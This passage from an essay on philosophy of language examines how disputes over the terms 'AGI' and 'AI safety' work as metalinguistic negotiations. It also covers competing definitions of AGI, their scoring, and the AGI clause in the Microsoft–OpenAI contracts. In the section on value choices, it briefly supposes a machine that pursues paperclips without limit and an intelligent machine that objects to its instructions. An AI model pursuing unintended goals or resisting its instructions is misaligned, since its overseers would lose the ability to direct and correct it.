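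Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word, but the word's functional role explains why a sensible person might refuse. If the radio speaker agrees to say only that Secretariat is an athlete "in the broad sense", he or she will find it harder to claim for the horse the admiration that goes with the plain word. Plunkett and Sundell point out that people can have this reason to reject a paraphrase even when they understand it and would think the argument worth having in its new form. The paraphrase helps in a philosophy seminar, where people want to clarify what is at issue, but a speaker on the radio or at a political rally has to work with listeners' existing attitudes to the word. For the same reason, a company that wants investors to hear that it has built AGI would gain little by announcing that it has built AGI₁.

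Some words have hardly any functional role. Plunkett and Sundell concede that it may not matter much which states we include in the American Midwest, but they think it can matter a great deal whether people regard a government's anti-drug policy as part of a "war". How much the use of "AGI" matters depends on what investors, officials and journalists do when they accept that a system is AGI. If they do nothing differently, the people arguing may still disagree about usage, but they have little reason to spend time on it.

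Plunkett and Sundell argue that people negotiating how to use a word can be mistaken, sometimes on both sides, so the outcome doesn't depend only on who bargains harder. In their example, a plant biologist and a chef argue in a biology classroom about whether a tomato is a fruit. The chef's definition suits the kitchen, but the biologist's suits the classroom better, and not just by convention, because it groups things that belong together in nature. Likewise, if ARC Prize's definition of AGI turned out to predict how systems cope with unfamiliar jobs, researchers would have a reason to prefer it, though lawmakers might want a definition that a court could check more easily.

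### The topic of an argument and the reason for having it

The radio speakers probably care about "athlete" because they disagree about something else, such as whether horses deserve the kind of recognition we give to human champions. Plunkett and Sundell deny that this is what the speakers are really arguing about. They compare the speakers to Martha and George, who are shopping for a car and argue about whether Subarus are good cars. Martha and George argue because they differ over which car to buy, but the topic of their argument is the merits of Subarus. In the same way, the immediate topic on the radio is how to use "athlete". The speakers' views about horses explain why they care about the word, but are not part of what they express.

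Plunkett and Sundell don't seem to follow their own distinction between topic and reason when they discuss torture. They claim that a speaker who excludes waterboarding from "torture" communicates that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic. But someone could think waterboarding cruel, want it banned, and still prefer a narrow definition so that "torture" keeps its force, so the distinction is a better guide here than their claim.

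If we apply that distinction to AI, calling a dispute over a word "about priorities" can mean that the parties press for different uses of the word because they rank aims or harms differently. It can't mean that "this is AI safety work" means "this work should come first", because someone can say without contradiction that correcting a biased hiring program is AI safety work and that it should wait. Nor can it mean that the parties don't really disagree about usage, because whoever writes the next call for grants still has to use "AI safety" in one way or another.

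The claim also doesn't follow from the fact that people are negotiating, since different predictions or self-interest can lead them to negotiate too. A single argument can have several of these causes. Plunkett and Sundell (2023) add in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that people often express several disagreements in one exchange, and that the one they express most directly may not be the most important.

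### Motives and audiences

The 2023 paper lists many reasons for entering a metalinguistic negotiation. People may want to agree on terms so that their research goes more smoothly, to win a political campaign, or to bear witness to what they think is right, with no hope of changing anyone's mind. Some want to intimidate an opponent, or to show which group they belong to by using its vocabulary. Others argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich because they enjoy it. Plunkett and Sundell add that people may not know their own motives and may reject an accurate account of them. Speakers can also act in bad faith. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds that "agentic" lets developers suggest autonomy and initiative, then retreat to a minimal technical meaning if someone presses them, and it lists "general intelligence" among the terms that work similarly.

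Speakers differ in their intended audience as well as their motives. In the 2023 version of the chili case, two business partners are alone, writing a menu. Both want the restaurant to succeed, and they expect to agree on how to use "spicy". The speakers on sports radio may not expect to agree. Each may be addressing the listeners instead, perhaps hoping to change how people treat racehorses, and may think the effort worthwhile even if the other speaker never concedes anything.

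Public arguments about AGI look more like the radio example than the restaurant example. Brockman made his remark about the AGI era to journalists, who were likely to repeat it, and Marcus published his denial. If a mediator showed them that they use "AGI" differently, they might both say that they already knew, but they would still have their readers to think about. The method of elimination works best when the people talking want to understand each other, and many people who argue over "AGI" in public are trying to influence someone else.

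Speakers also differ in how widely they want a usage to spread. A couple looking for a house may agree with their estate agent on what counts as a "walkable" neighbourhood, without expecting anyone else to adopt their standard. Two city planners may have to decide whether a patch of grass behind a dumpster counts as the "usable open space" that a new development must provide. They may expect their colleagues to follow their decision, but not planners in other cities. Political theorists arguing about "democracy" may want everyone to change how they use the word.

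So some apparent negotiations involve no conflict. One researcher might want "AGI" to have a certain meaning within a single paper, while a colleague is thinking about what it should mean in newspapers. Both could get what they want. Plunkett and Sundell mention a related possibility, in which one person is thinking about the morally best way to use a word and another about the way that best promotes knowledge. These two may be answering different questions, and so not disagree.

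### "This model is AGI" / "No, it isn't"

Plunkett and Sundell usually aim to show that metalinguistic negotiation is a plausible way to understand disputes of a certain kind. They rarely try to prove that a particular dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. In an invented case, we can stipulate the facts that are hard to establish in a real one.

Suppose a foundation has promised to open a fund for people who lose their jobs to AI "once AGI arrives". It never defined AGI, and now it asks two advisers, Ana and Ben, whether AGI has arrived. They agree about everything a new model can do. The model works with little supervision and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but it needs far more practice than a person does to learn an unfamiliar task. Ana uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Ben uses ARC Prize's.

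| | Ana: "This model is AGI" | Ben: "No, it isn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal statement | The model is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. (True) | The model can't acquire every human skill as efficiently as a human. (True) |
| View about usage | In making this decision, we should use "AGI" so that it covers the model. | In making this decision, we should use "AGI" so that it doesn't cover the model. |
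| Effect of the usage | The foundation opens the fund. | The fund stays closed for now. |
| Reason for caring | Helping people who have already lost their jobs comes first. | Saving money for those who will lose their jobs later comes first. |

Ben accepts that the model outperforms people at most such work, so his "No" rejects Ana's use of the word, even though it sounds like a denial of what she literally said. The immediate disagreement is about usage, and it matters because the foundation will act on the label. Each of them wants the word used in a particular way because of their priorities, so in this case the dispute can fairly be called one about priorities.

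Ana and Ben could say the same words for other reasons. Suppose they both want to help as many people as possible back into work, but Ana thinks most of the layoffs have already happened, while Ben expects most of them to come once models learn faster. They are still negotiating over how to use "AGI", but they disagree because their forecasts differ, so evidence about layoffs could lead them to agree. Or suppose the foundation had written a definition into its promise. Ana and Ben might then be arguing about what that definition means, which would make their dispute more like the one over whether Feynman is tall.

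One way to find out why they care is to imagine that the foundation drops the word and asks only whether to release the money. If Ana and Ben lose interest in whether the model is AGI but keep arguing about the fund, the fund was what they cared about. If they keep arguing about "AGI" as well, they must have had some other reason, or each may think the other has missed a fact about what AGI is.

"No, it isn't" can also be a rejection of the concept. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Someone who denies that a model is AGI on these grounds may be making a claim about how minds work, may want everyone to stop using the term, or both. They aren't asking for a stricter threshold, since in their view no machine or person could meet one.

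We have to guess what the speakers wanted in the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones likens "intelligence" to the contested concepts described by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, because calling something intelligent praises it, and the rival parties know that others dispute the term and use that to their advantage. If this is right, at least some of them weren't simply confused about each other's definitions, and we can reasonably interpret the argument as a negotiation over the word. But how the participants would describe their dispute also matters, and some might insist that they were arguing about intelligence, not about a word.

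### Arguing about a definition openly

Suppose Ana and Ben stop arguing about the model and draft a definition of AGI for the foundation. Ana says "AGI" should mean a system that can do most paid work, and Ben proposes a test of how fast a system learns. They are still doing what Plunkett and Sundell call conceptual ethics, because they are debating what a word should mean. But they now mention the word and state their proposals outright, whereas a metalinguistic negotiation in the strict sense requires people to press their views by using the word. The same people can do both. The 2023 paper describes two linguists who disagree over what to call an argument in their own paper, sometimes openly and sometimes through how they use the competing terms.

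Many papers about definitions in AI argue openly for a particular way of using a word. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says its method is conceptual engineering, the attempt to assess and improve our concepts, and argues that one conception of AI safety is the best. Readers can check the reasons it gives. When someone just says "that isn't AI safety", listeners have to infer both the proposal and the reasons for it, and they may infer wrongly. So an open debate about definitions is only weak evidence that people who apply the label in passing are taking sides in it, since some of them may never have considered another definition.

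### Value choices in definitions of AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that defining AGI requires choices about what is valuable. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Plunkett and Sundell say that "athlete" and "torture" can plausibly be understood in the same way. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having, and defining AGI as a goal for the field also means deciding what kind of technology is worth building.

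Economic definitions are the clearest example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss OpenAI's charter and a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Adopting either standard means choosing to measure success in the market. Other definitions differ over whether a machine must act in the physical world. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that it should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee, while Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks. Definitions also differ over whether intelligence means only being good at achieving given goals, or also includes judging whether a goal is worth achieving. A machine that fills the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent on the narrower view. On the wider view, an intelligent machine might object to its instructions,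 and people may disagree about whether they want one that does.

Even the choice of tasks can reflect a judgement about what matters. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explained why these abilities were less important than translation or writing code. Marcus regarded reasoning in arithmetic and logic as necessary for AGI. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but people can still ask which of a system's remaining weaknesses should count against it.

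A definition adopted purely for convenience, as people agree on a unit of measurement, can still depend on priorities. "Levels of AGI" initially takes this approach, aiming to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for assessing risks may not be the best one for measuring progress, and that the choice depends on which risks we think matter most. They also note that "Levels of AGI" rejects the money-making test partly because that test might create alignment risks, roughly the danger that a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. A concern about safety had therefore already affected the choice of definition.

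This is good evidence that a definition of AGI can favour some priorities over others, but weaker evidence about the priorities of the people who use it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves describe many of the choices as differences of emphasis that needn't exclude one another. People with opposed political aims might both want a measurable definition because they want to check what companies claim. A reporter who uses OpenAI's definition in an article about OpenAI may have no view on whether economic output matters more than care or ethical judgement.

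## The view that one side is right about what the word means

If "AGI" already has a meaning, then when two people disagree about whether Astra is AGI, one of them may simply be wrong. Someone who takes this view can accept that the two define the word differently and add that at least one definition is mistaken. For example, someone who thinks a fortnight is ten days has the wrong definition, and will get the date wrong when rent is due in a fortnight.

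### What could fix the meaning of "AGI"

Externalists think that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph, 2023) summarises their best-known example, in which a planet's rivers contain something that looks and behaves just like water but isn't H2O. Most people judge that it isn't water, and that it wouldn't have been water in 1750 either, when nobody could have told the difference. Hilary Putnam, who devised the example, also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart.

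So the wider community, its experts or the thing itself might give two speakers a shared meaning that neither could spell out. None of these obviously does so for "AGI". The public uses the word in several ways. Experts have a better claim to fix its meaning, because Musser reports that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped since. The AGI Society relied on experts when it compared Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. But researchers' definitions conflict, and AI has no equivalent of the International Astronomical Union, which had the standing to define "planet". If general intelligence itself is a real kind, as water is, researchers can still investigate it and find out that a definition is wrong.

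Defenders of shared meanings add that people treat their own definitions as open to correction. Someone who learns what waterboarding does to its victims may conclude that they were wrong about torture, not that they have started using the word in a new way. People who work on AI can change their minds about AGI in the same way. A researcher might think that any machine able to hold a conversation must be generally intelligent, and then meet a fluent chatbot that can't learn a simple card game. The researcher could naturally say, "I was wrong about what general intelligence takes."

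In reply to externalists, Plunkett and Sundell say they never assumed that the speakers mean different things. They claim only that speakers who do can still disagree. They also think that externalists need metalinguistic negotiation for some cases anyway. Suppose a British and an American employee of a catering company have eaten at the same restaurant. The British employee says the burgers come with chips, meaning french fries, and the American says they don't, meaning crisps. If neither has noticed the difference in dialect, their dispute is pointless. But they may know about the difference and be arguing over how to describe the dishes to clients, in which case a lot depends on how they use "chips". No sensible externalist would say that one dialect has the word wrong. Plunkett and Sundell conclude that it would be arbitrary to rule out such negotiations over words like "athlete" before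 looking at the details.

The example shows that people can negotiate over a word with settled meanings, but not that they are doing so over "AGI". British and American speakers learned "chips" in different places, whereas people who argue about AGI often read the same papers. But even if an externalist established what "AGI" currently means, that wouldn't show that we should keep that meaning. A dictionary couldn't have answered the campaigners Rudolph mentions, who said that a husband who forced sex on his wife had committed rape, when neither common usage nor the law classed it as rape.

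### Speakers who deny that they are arguing about a word

Most people who argue about whether a model is AGI would probably say they are arguing about the model. If the negotiation account is right, they are negotiating over a word and have misunderstood their own conversation. The philosopher Herman Cappelen counts this against the account, at least when both speakers reject its description of what they are doing.

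Plunkett and Sundell accept in their 2013 paper that speakers may be mistaken in this way, and that a disagreement about which concept to use may not look like one to the speakers or to the philosopher studying them. This is believable, but it makes their account harder to test, because a speaker's sincere denial that they are disagreeing about which concept to use no longer counts for much against it.

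Rudolph argues that every theory has to accept some error of this kind, because people sometimes disagree about what sort of dispute they are having. In 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a collection that put slavery at the centre of American history. In its opening essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence from Britain. A group of historians demanded a correction and said that the errors they had found were matters of verifiable fact. Defenders thought the claim about the colonists' motives was a question of interpretation, because it depended on how many colonists, and which ones, must have had a motive before we can say that "the colonists" had it. At least one side was therefore mistaken about what sort of dispute it was.

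To explain how this happens, Rudolph represents what a conversation has left open as a set of pairs. Each pair combines a way the world might be with a way of interpreting the words. When people accept an assertion, they discard the pairs on which it is false. We can apply this to AGI, though Rudolph doesn't. Suppose people all know that a new model outperforms humans at most paid work, but they don't know how efficiently it learns. They also haven't chosen between the definition in OpenAI's charter and ARC Prize's.

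| What the model is like | Charter's definition | ARC Prize's definition |
|---|---|---|
| It learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | AGI | AGI |
| It learns less efficiently than people do | AGI | Not AGI |

If someone says "This model is AGI" and the others accept it, they rule out only the bottom-right pair. They can't tell whether they have learned something about the model or accepted a proposal about the word. Once tests show that the model learns slowly, only the bottom row is left, so accepting the same sentence can only favour the charter's definition. A listener who hasn't seen the tests may still take it for a factual claim.

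Rudolph's account makes it easy to turn a dispute into one about interpretation. If someone knows that broccoli has no seeds but insists that it is a fruit, saying that they categorise fruits differently, Rudolph agrees that the dispute is about how to interpret "fruit". But the person who replies "that's obviously false" can still be right to reject the claim, because some interpretations are worse than others. An interpretation may depart from common usage for no good reason, cut across scientific categories, make a moral harm harder to recognise, or be adopted in bad faith.

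Sometimes the facts settle the dispute. Two people may both want to use "the Midwest" as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does, and disagree only because one wrongly thinks the bureau's Midwest includes Buffalo. They will agree once they look it up. In other cases, people call a dispute factual to rule out any other interpretation. Rudolph compares this to a parent who says "We don't jump on the bed" to a child who is jumping on it. A researcher who says it's simply a fact that language models aren't AGI may be doing something similar.

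Rudolph therefore agrees with Plunkett and Sundell about the nature of most of these disputes, but allows that one side may have the better argument. That may satisfy someone who thinks there is a right answer about what "AGI" means, unless they also insist that the answer was fixed before anyone argued about it.

### The same argument in two languages

The philosopher Kaoru Ando turned another of Cappelen's objections into a conversation, which Oda describes in *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Cross-Linguistic Disputes*. Two people both understand English and Japanese, but one speaks only English and the other only Japanese. The first says that waterboarding is torture, and the second denies it in Japanese, using the word *gōmon*. They seem to disagree, but they use no word in common whose use they could be negotiating. Cappelen and Ando conclude that they must be arguing about waterboarding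 itself.

Plunkett and Sundell have replied to Cappelen, but Oda thinks they treat his objection as one about speakers who misunderstand themselves, which doesn't directly answer Ando's version. Their 2013 paper contains the beginnings of a better answer, where they say that people who have never met and share no language can hold opposed views about which concept should play a certain role in how we think and act. On that reading, the English and Japanese speakers disagree about which concept should guide the treatment of prisoners, whatever words they use for it.

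Oda considers several other replies. One is that the speakers may assume a word and its translation should have the same meaning. Another is that one speaker may be conveying that waterboarding is bad, and the other that it isn't. But Oda points out that this would explain the disagreement without any negotiation over words. Oda doesn't reject the account, but thinks its supporters need to explain more fully how people convey views about a word's usage just by using it. The objection is also weaker against the claim that some, though not necessarily all, disputes about torture are negotiations.

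"AI safety" would be a harder case than "torture". German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so an English speaker and a German speaker couldn't assume that their terms should match. They could still disagree about which projects a joint research fund should support. If the fund's rules appeared in both languages, they would also have to negotiate which words to use in each.

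### Arguing about the wrong thing

Marques (2017) argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that a metalinguistic negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a genuine disagreement about values. Marques is arguing against one of Sundell's later claims, that negotiations over words can fully explain evaluative disputes about taste and beauty.

Marques uses an imagined case to show that people can negotiate over the word "beautiful" without disagreeing about beauty, if negotiating only means pressing for a use that suits the speakers' goals. A bad art critic has always refused to praise an exceptional painter. The painter seduces him, and he finally writes that her painting is beautiful. His use of the word serves their aims but has nothing to do with the merits of the painting.

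To show that it isn't necessary, Marques describes two people who agree about all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They aren't in the same conversation, have no common goal, and aren't trying to change how anyone uses the word. Marques also cites experiments by Liao, McNally and Meskin in which people treated words like "beautiful" differently from words like "tall". We need the conversation to supply a standard to judge that something is tall, but not to call a statue beautiful.

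Plunkett and Sundell's 2013 paper predates this criticism and makes a more modest claim than the one Marques attacks. They say they are not arguing that any particular kind of evaluative talk must be given the metalinguistic analysis. They also hold that people can disagree without ever having a dispute, so they can accept that Marques's two viewers disagree. But they would have to add that the viewers disagree about which concept of beauty to use, while Marques thinks it more plausible that the viewers simply disagree about beauty.

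Plunkett and Sundell are also cautious about the most basic evaluative words, such as "should" or "good". If we treated an argument over "should" as an argument about how we should use "should", we would need the disputed word to describe the argument. They allow that such disputes may require a shared meaning. If so, two people who disagree about which AI harms we ought to prevent first may have an ordinary disagreement, even if their argument over "AI safety" is a negotiation over how to use the term.

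The critic has counterparts in AI. A company that wants investors to hear "AGI" can push for a broad use of the word without having any view about intelligence, so a negotiation over the word doesn't show that the parties disagree about what intelligence is. The two viewers could be two researchers who have never read each other's work and who reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is generally intelligent. One of them is right only if there is a fact about whether the system is generally intelligent.

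### An attempt to find the right definition

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the argument with a measurement. The 33 authors include Marcus, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They specify these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

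Hendrycks and colleagues test a system on ten broad abilities, using tasks adapted from ones psychologists give people. They might ask it to recall the ending of a story from the day before, or to pick out a shape after it has been rotated. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. In August 2026 the group's website for the definition still gave scores only for those two models. Newer models would presumably score higher.

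*A Definition of AGI* describes its weights as "one of many possible configurations" and makes them equal to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that equal weighting "isn't neutral", because it amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. Reynolds compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of properties because of causes such as common ancestry and reproduction, even though the species has fuzzy boundaries. If intelligence is like this, some abilities do more than others to hold the cluster together, and we should be able to find out which. Reynolds suggests basing the weights on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, then adjusting them for which abilities seem to depend on which. Reynolds offers the numbers only as an illustration and expects other researchers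 to defend different ones.

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Weight in Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
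| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |

Reynolds doesn't apply these weights to the two models. Doing so raises GPT-4's score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%. This is surprising, because Reynolds's main complaint was that equal weights give too high a score to a system that can't store new memories. The illustrative weights penalize such a system even less, since they give memory storage a weight of 7% instead of 10%.

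The score depends more on how the abilities are combined than on how they are weighted. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same ten abilities but gives less credit for strengths when a system also has severe weaknesses, and GPT-5 gets 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this would mean scoring a system by its worst ability, and GPT-5 would get zero.

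But none of this affects which systems count as AGI under the definition. On any of these methods, a system scores 100% if it gets full marks for every ability, and less otherwise. The weights only change how far away AGI appears to be. Whether a system has reached it depends on which abilities are on the list and how well it must do on each.

The list rests on real findings about people, but Hendrycks and colleagues had to edit it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with an earlier list of 16 broad abilities by McGrew. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of these, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because they want to measure the mind and not the body. They also change the remaining ten, splitting the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into two abilities and merging processing speed and reaction time into one. If they had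 kept long-term memory as one ability and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

Aguilera Briones makes a similar distinction. Psychologists developed the theory independently of the dispute over AI, but people working on AI later chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and how to certify a result. Aguilera Briones still sees an advantage in borrowing the structure from psychology. It fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones a model turns out to be bad at.

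Abilities also may not go together in machines as they do in people. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the finding that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers had begun building models that reason at length before answering. The earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, so the fall may be due to chance. Part of the correlation also arises because later models tend to be better at everything. But if the pattern in machines does shift when engineers change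 their methods, we can't assume that a list drawn from human abilities picks out a real kind of thing in AI.

Even a perfect account of human abilities would leave some choices about the definition open. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to compare machines with a well-educated adult rather than an average adult or an expert. They add that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which many well-educated adults presumably lack. They also reject a standard reportedly considered by OpenAI and Microsoft, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions too. That is a good reason for a scientist not to define general intelligence by profit, but it would not help a company that had signed a contract using that definition.

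## Does anything turn on the word? AGI in the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts

From 2019 onwards, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and received rights to its technology. For almost seven years, the companies' contracts provided that some of those rights would end if OpenAI built AGI. The companies revised the terms several times, and they appear to have removed AGI from them in April 2026. We can therefore compare what each company stood to gain from the label before and after that date.

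### A decision for OpenAI's board

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. OpenAI wrote at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's website later explained that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that AGI would fall outside Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms (quoted in CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*).

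The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a court exhibit. It defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't specify how to measure work. Suppose economists divide all paid work into ten equal blocks of hours, and a new model outperforms people in six of them. Those six include much data entry and customer service, and together account for only 40% of all wages. The model then outperforms humans at most work if we measure it in hours, but not if we measure it by what employers pay. Two lawyers could agree on these figures and on everything else about the model, and still not know whether Microsoft had a right to use it.

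Both the loose definition and the procedure favoured OpenAI, because its board could have picked whichever measure suited it. Fortune (2025) reported that observers saw the board's power as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration of AGI. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. GeekWire reported that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that it would also have ended Microsoft's existing licences.

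Microsoft had no direct protection against a declaration of AGI, but its investment gave it an effective veto over what the partnership agreement called "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change to OpenAI's structure. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed Microsoft's approval, and a large round of funding depended on the restructuring. A board that had declared AGI just to escape the licence would have antagonised a partner it still needed.

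The clause also had a purpose beyond bargaining, at least on paper. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a licence that covered AGI would have given one company a commercial claim on it. Willison quotes a story that the columnist Matt Levine made up in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors the capped return they had agreed to, and goes back to working for humanity. The investors object but have no legal recourse. If the board had ever used the clause like that, a dispute with Microsoft over whether the system was AGI would fairly plainly have been about priorities, since the board would have been putting the public ahead of investors. The board never declared that OpenAI had built AGI, so we don't know whether it would have done so for that reason or to get better terms.

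### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different standard in an undisclosed 2023 contract. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That figure was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

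Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that the iPhone also earns billions works only if profit was the whole test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the required profit. This combined test is harder to pass than either standard alone, and the iPhone would fail it. The words "only when" in The Information's report fit both readings.

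The reported standard was the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn them first. The companies could still have argued about how much a new model would bring in, over how many years and at what prices. But OpenAI would have had trouble making the case while it was losing money, and it didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

The profit test therefore favoured Microsoft. It made an early declaration of AGI difficult and extended Microsoft's rights until OpenAI had technology that could pay its early investors the full returns they were due. Those returns were capped, but in 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it constrained anyone much. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded from the report that OpenAI was more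 stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

It isn't clear how much still depended on the word by then. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone called it AGI. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue sharing and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies' software uses the models) would all continue through 2030. The announcement didn't mention AGI. Yet later that year Fortune and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that an AGI declaration could have cut the old terms short. Perhaps the rights would have lasted until 2030 unless an AGI declaration ended them sooner. That would reconcile Microsoft's announcement with the news reports, but it would still contradict the anonymous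 source's account.

### The expert panel

On October 28, 2025, the companies replaced the board's sole judgement with a procedure in which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

The panel requirement helped Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights alone. OpenAI still chose when to start the process, and it had the most to gain from starting it, because the revenue share would stop once the panel verified AGI. Transformer put Microsoft's share at roughly 20%, and GeekWire reported that OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. If the share applied to all of that revenue, the panel's decision would have affected roughly $4 billion a year, and more as OpenAI grew.

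But the companies had also made the word matter less. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with others, which suggests that both were preparing for a looser partnership.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, published its criteria or explained what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, the two chief executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, offered no shared definition. Both had played down the term earlier that year, and Altman had called it "not a super useful term". Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to talk about building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they planned to define what that meant when the time came.

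People who think a term is useless for describing AI can still have strong views about how a panel should apply it if billions of dollars depend on the answer. So the two men's lack of interest in the term doesn't show that their companies agreed on its use, though it suggests that neither company's interest in the clause came from a theory of general intelligence.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). The companies evidently thought the definition important enough to reaffirm in public, but they still didn't state it, so it might have been the 2019 wording, the profit test or something else.

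### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies amended the contract again. The April 27 announcement (OpenAI, 2026) didn't contain the term "AGI". OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from selling OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* put that share at 20%.

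| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with or without AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as exclusive host of the API | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
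| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not announced |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not announced |

Willison, Field (in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*) and Foley (2026, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*) all took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. This is hard to doubt for the payments, and exclusivity can't depend on AGI if it has ended. The evidence is weaker for the last two rows. The companies may have dropped those terms too, or left them out of a short announcement.

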